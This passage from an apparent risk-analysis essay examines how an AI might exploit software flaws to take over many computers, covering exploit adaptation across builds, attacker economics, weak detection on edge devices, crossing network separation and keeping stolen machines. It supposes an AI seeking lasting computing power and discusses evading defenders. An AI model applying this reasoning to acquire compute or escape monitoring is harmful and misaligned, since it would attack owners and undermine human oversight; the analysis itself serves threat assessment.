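The 5% in the calculation depends partly on how many builds each exploit works on. If an AI adapted each exploit to more builds and raised its reach from 5% of hosts to 20%, the AI would need only four flaws, instead of 14, to reach half the hosts, because four would cover 59%. Adapting exploits would therefore increase the danger from shared components much more than the danger from rare programs, which may have only one build.

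An attacker can decide whether to adapt an exploit by applying the break-even rule to each build. If an adaptation costs $1,000 and each machine is worth $10, the attacker breaks even at 100 exploitable machines. The attacker has already paid to find the flaw, so adapting the exploit to another build costs less than attacking a new component.

Spyware makers were already doing this kind of work for particular devices in 2025. Browsers run web pages inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area meant to keep a malicious page away from the rest of the device. The escapes that Google's researchers examined used flaws in the operating system or in the software that runs the device's hardware, rather than in the sandbox itself. Some depended on the make of the phone's graphics chip. Spyware makers put in this effort because access to certain phones is very valuable. AI could make the same effort worthwhile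 for ordinary phones.

An AI system can often download the common builds of open-source software and test an exploit on each without contacting a victim. Wiz's researchers adapted their PHP2Shell exploit to several applications within hours. But the attacker still has to find out which build a target runs, and many servers don't reveal it. The group that attacked firewalls with PHP2Shell had a list of suitable versions but got into only one target in ten.

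Tailoring an exploit to nearly every build of a common component therefore looks possible, but nobody has demonstrated it on the live internet. It also wouldn't help against hosts that the attacker can't reach or that have the flawed feature switched off.

### What would still limit an attack?

Someone would notice an attack on half the world's computers. Security companies watch for unusual connections, and the unused internet addresses that recorded attempts against Log4Shell would receive the new exploits too. Once defenders had a copy of an exploit, filtering services could block it before a patch was ready. The AI would have to move so quickly that defenders could not react, or so slowly that it blended in with ordinary traffic. Moving slowly would give other researchers time to find and fix the same flaws.

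Detection is weakest on edge devices. Charrier and colleagues explain that most routers and security appliances can't run the monitoring software that companies use on laptops and servers, so the count of 14 edge-device zero-days is probably too low. An attacker could stay on such a device for a long time. The device would have little computing power, but the attacker could use it to reach more powerful machines inside the network.

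Network separation makes an attacker take several steps. Suppose 50% of an organisation's servers are reachable only from a separate internal network, and an attacker who gets into the outer network has a 30% chance of crossing into the inner one. Without the separation, a single break-in could spread to every server. Each attempt to cross also gives someone another chance to notice the attacker. AI could improve the attacker's odds by finding flaws in the equipment that separates the networks, which is often made by the same companies whose VPN appliances attackers already favour. A machine with no network connection is much harder to reach.

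Most uses of a stolen computer also require the attacker to keep it. Owners restart machines, install patches and erase infected disks. If they recovered 10% of the remaining stolen machines each day, the attacker would still have 48% after a week and 4% after 30 days. To keep the same number, the attacker would have to take over new machines as fast as owners recovered others, and would need new flaws as patches fixed the old ones.

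A criminal who steals data may need access for only an hour, so recovery after a week comes too late. A spy may need access for months, but only to one network, where a few hidden footholds are enough. An AI that wanted lasting computing power would have the hardest task, because it would have to stay on many machines while using them heavily. The owners of the most useful chips pay for the electricity and sell computing time by the hour, so they have good reason to notice when someone else is using the chips.
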